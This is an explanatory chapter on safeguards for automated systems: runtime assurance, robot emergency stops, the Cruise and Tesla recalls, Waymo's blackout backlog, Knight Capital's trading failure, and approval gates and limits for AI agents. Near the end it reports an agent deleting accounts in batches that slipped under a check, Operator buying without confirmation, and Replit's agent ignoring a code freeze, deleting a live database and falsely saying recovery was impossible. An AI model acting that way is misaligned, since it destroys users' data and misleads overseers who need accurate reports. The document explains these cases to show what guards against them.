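Duplicating parts does little good when a learned controller works as built but makes a bad decision, and testing cannot rule out such decisions. According to *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, current verification methods cannot bring highly complex autonomous systems up to the certification levels that safety-critical aerospace software must meet.

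The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s, avoids this problem. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, while a monitor checks its behaviour. When a switching rule is met, a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly verified takes over.

This approach is generally called runtime assurance, and the standards body ASTM covers it for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269. Under ASTM (2021), the monitor disengages the complex function if that function is not operating correctly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, and then starts a recovery function. ASTM's examples include ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot. The AI Standards Hub notes that a person can serve as either the complex function or the recovery function, so a pilot might take over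 from an autopilot, or software might take over from a pilot.

The switching rule is hard to set because the simple controller needs time to act. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the simple controller starts braking at 5 m/s² half a second after the switch.

- **Distance covered during the delay:** 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres
- **Distance covered while braking:** 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

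The switch must therefore come at least 50 metres before the obstacle. For a speed v, a delay t and a braking rate a, the minimum distance is d = vt + v²/(2a).

If the complex controller is still in charge at 49 metres, the simple controller can no longer prevent a collision, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong. The monitor therefore has to switch while the simple controller can still prevent one, before it is clear whether the complex controller was about to brake. Some of those switches will turn out to have been unnecessary.

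A real monitor also needs a margin. If it checks the distance every tenth of a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, and if it can overestimate the distance by 5 metres, the threshold rises to 57 metres. If a wet road halved the braking rate, the original 50-metre threshold would rise to 90 metres. A threshold set for the worst road will make the monitor interrupt many harmless approaches in dry weather, but with one set for a dry road, the monitor will switch too late in the rain.

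Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that any remaining surprises in a learned component inside such an architecture will not affect the system's safety. That is true only if the monitor's measurements are right, the brakes perform as assumed and the simple controller's action is safe in the circumstances. The simple controller must also be switched on, unlike the Volvo's own emergency braking in Tempe.

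### Emergency stops and robots that fall

Industrial robots have a cruder safeguard, the red emergency-stop button. Depending on the design, pressing it either cuts power to the motors immediately or brings the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. For an arm bolted to the floor, both methods are usually safe, because spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints when the current stops. But a person trapped between the arm and a wall stays trapped until somebody releases the brakes.

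A standing humanoid robot has no safe state without power. It stays upright only because its software keeps correcting its balance, so it falls when the motors switch off. If a rigid, uniform robot 1.7 metres tall toppled with its feet in place, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but it could still injure somebody. The person who pressed the stop button may be standing next to it.

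One solution is for the robot to crouch or kneel before the power goes off. The motors, computer and balance sensors must then keep working for another second or two, which makes the emergency stop a fail-operational function. Crouching may not work if the balance controller has failed. It could also increase the danger to a person caught in the robot's arms. In that case the robot should stop its arms at once and keep its legs powered, which a single power switch cannot do.

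Safety standards do not yet fully cover these machines. IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers, found that most robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine, meaning one that stays upright without actively balancing. ISO's current standard for industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), belongs to a series that ISO says does not address the risks of mobility.

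A new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers legged and wheeled machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, and the technical committee had begun consulting on it. A committee draft needs consensus in the committee, then approval from at least 75 per cent of the national member bodies that vote, and then a second vote on the final text (ISO, 2026). Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

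The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It would not cover a humanoid robot in a home or shop, although people there are less likely to know to stand clear of one before switching it off.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A vehicle can also stop safely and then cause harm by moving again to reach a better place. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco entered a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the path of a Nissan. The driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, and later fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise robotaxi.

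The robotaxi had correctly tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Its predictions were consistent with a collision between them, but its planning software did not account for one. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was when she landed in its lane. It reacted 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

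If Cruise's collision software registered a frontal collision with a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. If it registered a side impact, which it treated as less severe, the car would pull over in the outermost lane. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors supplying the software could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the neighbouring lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and registered a side impact.

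The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, with the woman underneath, and began moving again less than a tenth of a second later. It did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software rejected the position. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

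The car stopped dragging the woman after its software detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a mechanical malfunction and put the car into a degraded state, which triggered an immediate stop. No part of the system had recognised that a person was under the car. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first hit her.

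Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Apart from the mistake in the map, the dragging was therefore a performance limitation. The software responded wrongly because it got the woman's position wrong. Its uncertainty about whether she was a pedestrian did not matter, because the collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and similarly large objects as a vulnerable person.

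Pulling out of traffic is usually the safer choice, and it would have been after a minor scrape. After a collision with a person, though, moving unnecessarily is a much worse mistake than staying put unnecessarily, because it may crush somebody rather than block a lane. The software should have required strong evidence that nobody was underneath before it moved the car, but it had only tracking data that had become intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

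### The recall and the permit suspension

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, covered the collision-detection software in 950 driverless systems. The defect could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still in the October crash.

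After spending about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a little over 5 million miles when the crash occurred. The chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is about 5 per cent if the rate is one per 100 million miles, and about 39 per cent if it is one per 10 million. The more pessimistic end of Cruise's range therefore fits the record better.

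California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again after the impact. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that an engineer had reported the movement on an internal channel at 3:45 on the morning after the crash. By 6:28 a.m., staff had a 45-second video showing the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met federal regulators at 10:30 and the DMV at 11:30.

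In those meetings, Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself", and they played it or tried to. Poor internet connections probably kept the regulators from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise gave the DMV a copy of the video ten days later. It showed journalists only a shorter clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, and kept showing that clip that day after its leaders knew about the dragging.

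Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. The finding about intent is less secure than the timeline, because the firm did not interview the regulators and could not establish conclusively which video the DMV had seen. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) observes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors.

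Cruise paused all its driverless operations on 26 October. In December, the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulated Cruise's service, ordered the company to explain why it should not face sanctions for withholding information. Cruise offered in January 2024 to settle for $75,000, and larger federal penalties followed later that year. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive had already resigned, and the company had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees.

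## When can a person take over?

An attentive human driver would have investigated before moving the Cruise car again, but nobody was in it. Many automated systems rely on a person to step in at such moments, either from the driver's seat or remotely. A driver may need time to work out what is happening, and a remote operator may be busy with another car.

### Ten seconds to respond

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the steps of a handover. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. It first limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, but the 2023 version allows up to 130. They are Level 3 systems, so where national law permits,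 drivers can watch a film until the car signals them to take over.

The regulation's term for this request is a "transition demand". For a problem known in advance, such as the end of the motorway section, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For unexpected problems, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, and for failures in the system itself, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects them.

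| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Asks the driver to take over, shuts off films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning more insistent |
| From 10 seconds | Begins an automatic stop, with hazard lights on, if the driver has not responded |
| At a standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until somebody drives it away |

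During the automatic stop, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 kilometres per hour, it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that rate. It must therefore signal the driver to take over at least 524 metres before the end of the section.

Some events leave no time for a handover. After a severe failure, the car may begin its stop at once. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake as hard as necessary or swerve, without waiting for the driver. This ability to act without the driver matters more than the length of the warning, because even a long warning doesn't help when a lorry sheds its load just ahead.

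The car must also check that the driver can respond. It asks the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or unfasten their seat belt. The driver counts as available only if they have shown at least two signs of it in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it asks them to take over. If each step took as long as the regulation allows, a driver who passed out could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, then fail to respond to the warning for 15 and to the request for 10. The car would drive itself for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at top speed, before it began to stop.

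A driver who takes hold of the wheel when asked to take over gets control once the car confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead. Where a driver is looking is easy to measure, but the regulation has no direct test of whether they understand what is on the road, which takes longer than looking at it.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

A driver makes small corrections all the time, and in doing so keeps track of the traffic, the grip of the tyres and the car behind. When software makes the corrections, the driver stops collecting this information and has to gather it again when taking over. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them. She was writing mainly about industrial plants,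 but her argument applies just as well to cars.

Most takeover experiments use a driving simulator. The simulated car drives itself while the participant reads, plays a game or watches the road. An alarm then sounds, often because a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane a few seconds ahead, and the researchers measure how long the participant takes to start braking or steering.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a light. They were slower if they had been looking at something else, and slower still if they were holding a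 device.

Ten seconds is well above the average of 2.7, but the handover also has to work for the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. People react quickly to a stationary lorry partly because they can see that they must, so a short takeover time in an experiment does not show that they would react as quickly to a less urgent request.

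*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers took to resume control with no hazard ahead. In a simulator, 26 drivers either monitored the system or read until the car signalled them to take over. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were monitoring and 6.1 for those who were reading, but the slowest took 26 and 29 seconds respectively. By then, a car following Regulation 157 could already have been stopping, although a more insistent warning at 4 seconds might have made those drivers respond sooner.

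Drivers may also need time to drive well after they take the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, *Transition to Manual* (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the switch to manual control to steer steadily. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) pooled 51 experiments and examined the speed and quality of takeovers. Drivers generally did worse when they had less time or had been doing something that occupied their eyes and hands.

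Participants in simulator studies know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen, whereas a commuter may have gone months without a request to take over. This probably makes drivers perform better in simulators than they would on the road. But nobody in a simulator can be hurt, so participants may also take less care.

Drivers may fail to take over even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people used a very reliable driver-assistance system on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28 per cent) drove into the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

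### The Tesla Autopilot recall

Those 76 drivers received no request to take over, and neither do many users of Level 2 systems. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and step in whenever it makes a mistake. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system.

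NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those 59.

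In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers were still sufficiently engaged by Tesla's own measure, which was based on something easier to fake, or at least easier to do absent-mindedly, than paying attention.

Autopilot's steering made the problem worse. In other Level 2 cars that NHTSA tested, the lane-centring paused when the driver nudged the wheel and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from steering at all. It could also confuse them, because the cruise control stayed on. In 55 of the crashes that the investigators studied in detail, the driver seemed to have switched off Autopilot's steering without realising it, a mistake that engineers call mode confusion. Of those 55 cars, 43 crashed within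 5 seconds.

These figures show a repeated kind of crash that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe, and NHTSA based its finding of a defect on that pattern. It concluded that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot very freely with only a weak check on them. The figures do not give a crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly reported a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags fire in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. The sample also leaves out every case where an Autopilot driver looked up in time.

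Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. It made clear in the filing that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The remedy was an over-the-air software update. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists the remedy's five parts.

| Problem | Change |
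|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that the steering is off | An optional setting that switches off the cruise control as well, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
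| Drivers overlook the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars as one reason for the new investigation. They included all the main types from the first investigation: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five unnoticed steering shutdowns.

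Twenty crashes in about four months, among some two million cars, cannot show whether the crash rate rose or fell. NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing exposure figures, including weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update. It also had doubts that did not depend on crash counts. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The remedy for mode confusion was off by default in cars already on the road, so owners who never turned it on had no more protection from mode confusion than before. Drivers could also turn it on or off while driving.

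By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 per cent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers now pay more attention. As of early October 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result of its inquiry.

Concern about inattentive drivers has spread to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires constant supervision. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether it detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, pressed the government in September 2026 to act on misuse of both systems. He cited 43 videos collected by NBC News that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos suggest that the monitoring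 can miss sleeping drivers, though they don't show how common sleeping is.

### Help from a distance

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat who can take over. When its software cannot reliably determine what to do, the car can send camera images and a question to a person in an operations centre, such as whether a lane is closed or whether a police officer is waving the car through. The person answers or suggests a route, and the car carries out the manoeuvre with its own sensors and brakes. This is called remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes the car over the network.

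Remote driving needs a fast, steady connection for the whole manoeuvre. Suppose a remote driver receives pictures 0.2 seconds late and each command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the car. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 4 metres in that time, not counting the driver's reaction time. The car also needs a way to stop by itself if the connection drops.

Remote assistance can tolerate a delay of a second or two, because the car keeps monitoring for pedestrians and can brake on its own. But somebody must be free to answer. Waiting 10 seconds at a junction only annoys other drivers, but after 10 minutes the car is obstructing traffic. The operator must therefore have enough trained staff on duty for the busiest moments, and the car needs a suitable place to wait.

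Smith also raises the possibility, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that a car could reject every option its human assistant offers. Software that checks human advice helps protect against a tired or mistaken assistant, but it can leave a car stuck even when the assistant is right about what to do.

Smith also questions whether some of these cars count as Level 4. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits would qualify. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is closer to Level 3. On this view, the remote assistant does part of the job that the system is supposed to do alone.

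### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a failure in the utility PG&E's network cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major roads. Waymo's robotaxis were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains what happened. The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Images appeared to show robotaxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, in some cases blocking one another. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to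 their depots in waves.

The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could often handle a dark signal. How often they failed is unknown, because Waymo did not say how many requests the cars sent, how long the answers took or how many cars got stuck. Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. That is plausible for the city as a whole, but it does not explain why a robotaxi would stop where a human driver would keep moving.

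Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested several explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The mobile network might have failed along with the power, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. The company's account supports an overloaded queue as at least part of the explanation, but it leaves unclear whether Waymo also managed the queue badly. Smith notes that when one robotaxi blocks another, staff may have to free a particular car first, which is difficult if the software treats every car as a separate case.

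Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and said they had worked during smaller outages. It has since changed the software so that cars receive information about power cuts in their area and can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans.

The change should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Whether that makes the crossings more dangerous depends on how often the assistants had been correcting the cars, which Waymo has not disclosed either.

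The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service, said after the blackout that it was looking into the incident. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for planning that goes beyond a review of one company. They want developers, regulators and local officials to prepare together for lost communications and for times when assistants or the crews who retrieve stranded cars are overwhelmed.

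### How a queue gets out of hand

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose an operator has 40 assistants on duty and each request takes one of them 30 seconds, so together they can clear 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 40 a minute, so about half the staff are free at any moment and hardly any car has to wait.

Then the power fails and the fleet sends 200 requests a minute. The assistants still clear 80, so the backlog grows by 120 every minute. After 5 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and if the assistants answer in order, the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. Even if the power returns then and requests drop back to 40 a minute, the assistants will need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

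In a real fleet, the growth would slow as more cars stopped, since a waiting car does not send another request. But stopped cars may block others, which then need help too. Some requests will also be out of date by the time an assistant opens them, because a police officer has started directing traffic or the car ahead has moved. Smith warns that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays escalate beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

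The operator in this example was not careless, but a power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to ask for help at once. If the requests were independent and averaged 40 a minute, the chance of more than 80 in any given minute would be roughly 1 in 100 million, and doubling the staff needed for the average would look excessive. As with two steering channels on one cable, nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause.

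To keep up with 200 requests a minute, the operator would need 100 assistants, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Alternatively, the assistants could answer in 12 seconds instead of 30, perhaps by giving one answer for all the cars at the same junction. The cars could also ask less often, as Waymo's now should. It is safest if each car can clear the junction and park without an answer, because this works even when the whole fleet needs help at once.

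If a thousand cars with drivers in the seat ask for help at once, no queue forms because each request goes to that car's own driver, but many of those drivers will not have been watching the road. Remote assistants are at work and expecting questions, but each serves many cars, so requests can queue. A company that has staff approve the actions of its AI agents may also have each person covering many agents, and it can face the same queue if one faulty update makes every agent ask at once.

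## How are chatbots and software agents stopped, limited and reversed?

Trading software sends thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one, so people cannot approve each order. Financial regulators therefore required automatic limits and emergency stops long before companies gave AI agents access to their files and accounts. The best-known failure of these controls involved ordinary software without machine learning, but an AI agent can fail in much the same way, by repeating a bad action at high speed while staff look for the cause.

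### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software traded out of control for about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

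In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

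Knight could have found the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to the router, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

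Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the router, which kept trading while technicians searched for the fault. One attempted repair was a rollback, a return to an earlier working version. The technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old software had been harmless only as long as no flagged orders arrived, and those orders now started Power Peg on these servers too.

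According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Outlines Tech Roundtable Agenda*, the regulator refused to reverse the trades, and a group of rivals and fellow brokers rescued Knight in exchange for shares. Knight later paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. That rule already required limits that would stop erroneous orders. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but it had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

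### Limits, kill switches and market halts

A pre-trade limit checks an order before it leaves the firm. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes the UK version of the European rules on automated trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which requires a firm to block orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes and to cap the number of messages it sends. Limits on size would have done little for Knight, whose trades averaged only about 100 shares each. Another control in the same rules fits Knight's failure better. A firm must count how often a trading strategy has run and automatically disable the system after a set number of repeats, until a designated staff member switches it back on.

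A kill switch, which the rules call "kill functionality", lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet led to a trade. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm sent each order, so that it can stop one algorithm without stopping the others. Exchanges also need a kill switch. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member's systems cannot do so. Neither switch can undo completed trades, such as the 4 million that Knight made.

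Experts disagreed about whether a kill switch should work automatically. After Knight's loss, the four largest US stock exchanges said they were ready to set up switches that would trip when a member's trading passed a limit, Markets Media reported. At an SEC meeting that autumn, some executives worried that switches would trip too easily. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* reports that Lou Steinberg of the broker TD Ameritrade preferred a "human discussion" in some cases. SEC chair Mary Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the trade association SIFMA. The panel wanted several layers of thresholds and time to explain unusual trading before the switch tripped.

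It is usually cheaper for the software to pause first and for people to then discuss whether it should resume. A mistaken stop can be expensive, since it may leave a firm with one half of a trade but not the half meant to balance it. But at Knight's rate of loss, five minutes of discussion before stopping would have cost $50 million.

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading for everyone. The SEC first approved them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, summarised in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 share index before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Trading in an individual share pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds.

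These halts respond to prices, so they can miss a malfunction that does not move prices far enough. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market fell 9 per cent and rebounded without reaching the 10 per cent threshold then in force. The lower thresholds stopped trading four times in March 2020. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) concludes that the halts worked as designed and did no apparent harm, but that the evidence they calmed the market was inconclusive.

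If a service returns, say, five errors in a row, a software circuit breaker blocks further requests to it for a minute, then lets one through to test whether the service has recovered. This keeps an agent from flooding a service that is already failing.

### One database command

An AI agent's protections work in sequence, so an action must pass all of them before it can do lasting harm. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account, a login that a program uses.

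Suppose a mail-order seed company asks an agent to delete 200 test accounts that its developers left among its 95,000 customer accounts. The test accounts have no phone number, so the agent writes a command that deletes every account without one. That command also covers 40,000 real customers who never gave a phone number.

The database first checks the agent's permissions. A read-only login would block the deletion, but the job requires deletion, so the company has let the agent delete customer accounts and nothing else. The agent therefore cannot delete invoices or payroll records, but it can still delete the wrong customer accounts.

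The agent next tries its command on a test system, separate from the production system that serves customers. On a realistic copy of the data, the command would delete 40,200 accounts and the mistake would be obvious. If the developers filled the test system with invented customers who all have phone numbers, the command would delete exactly 200 accounts and appear to work.

Test data can also cause harm if it gets into production. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend exercise with test data, and one of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders, and it suffered the much larger loss ten months later.

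The command now goes to production, where a separate program inspects it before it runs. Pan and colleagues call such a check a policy gate and insist that the agent must not be able to waive it. The seed company's gate counts the records that a deletion would remove and holds any command that would remove more than 1,000. It therefore holds this one without information about which accounts are real. A second copy of the agent's model, used as the check instead, might have accepted the reasoning about phone numbers. But because the counting rule covers only deletions, it would let through a command that changed every customer's address to the same street.

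The gate sends the held command to an employee for confirmation. Whether the employee catches a harmful command depends largely on what the request tells them. Almost anyone would stop at "This will delete 40,200 of your 95,000 customers", but "The agent requests permission to run a database command" is easy to approve without thinking.

People also approve requests out of habit. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the employee sees one harmful request every five working days on average, among about a thousand similar ones. Reading each for ten seconds takes 33 minutes a day. This is the false-alarm problem again, and telling employees to read more carefully is unlikely to solve it. The company could instead require approval only for large or irreversible actions, perhaps five a day, and rely on the other protections for the rest.

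A confirmation step fails if the agent can act without it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Having the payment service refuse every charge until the user enters a code is safer than instructing the agent to ask first.

The seed company's employee clicks "approve". Deleting all 40,200 accounts at once takes too long and the database cancels the command, so the agent tries again in batches of 500. Each batch is below the gate's threshold, so it would have passed even if the employee had refused. The gate should have added up the deletions across the whole task. The company's limit of 20 deletion commands per task stops the agent after it has deleted 10,000 accounts.

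Limits on retries and spending work even when nobody understands the error, so an agent with a budget of £50 a day can waste no more than that. A retry limit is not enough for payments, because even one repeat charges the customer twice. The usual remedy is to attach a unique reference number to each payment so that the payment service can recognise and ignore repeats.

The last step is to restore the 10,000 deleted accounts from a backup. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at 3 p.m., the company would lose 13 hours of new orders. Many databases also keep a log of every change, which lets the company restore the data as it was at 2:59 p.m. instead. The agent's login must not be able to delete either the backup or the log, or one bad command could remove both the data and the means of recovering it.

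After the database is restored, 10,000 customers still have an automatic email telling them that their accounts are closed. Sending messages, paying money and publishing documents are all hard to undo, so human confirmation is most worthwhile for these actions. A delay can also help. If the company holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, it can still cancel them during that time.

### The Replit deletion

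Several of these protections were missing in July 2025, when an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The most detailed account comes from the customer, SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr had spent nine days building an application by describing what he wanted to the agent, a method known as "vibe coding". The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

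Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. The warnings were text for the model to read and did not change the agent's permissions, so the database still accepted its commands. No automatic control enforced the freeze, just as none had enforced Knight's $2 million limit. Replit also used a single database for development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised, so the agent's experiments ran alongside the company's real records.

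The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr wrote that the agent had "lied", but the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and may simply have produced a plausible answer without any information. In either case, nobody should rely on the agent that caused a failure to say whether the damage is reversible.

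Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and gave the agent access to the documentation. It also announced a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes without the agent making any. According to The Stack, Masad said the company was also preparing staging environments, where developers try out a finished version before release.

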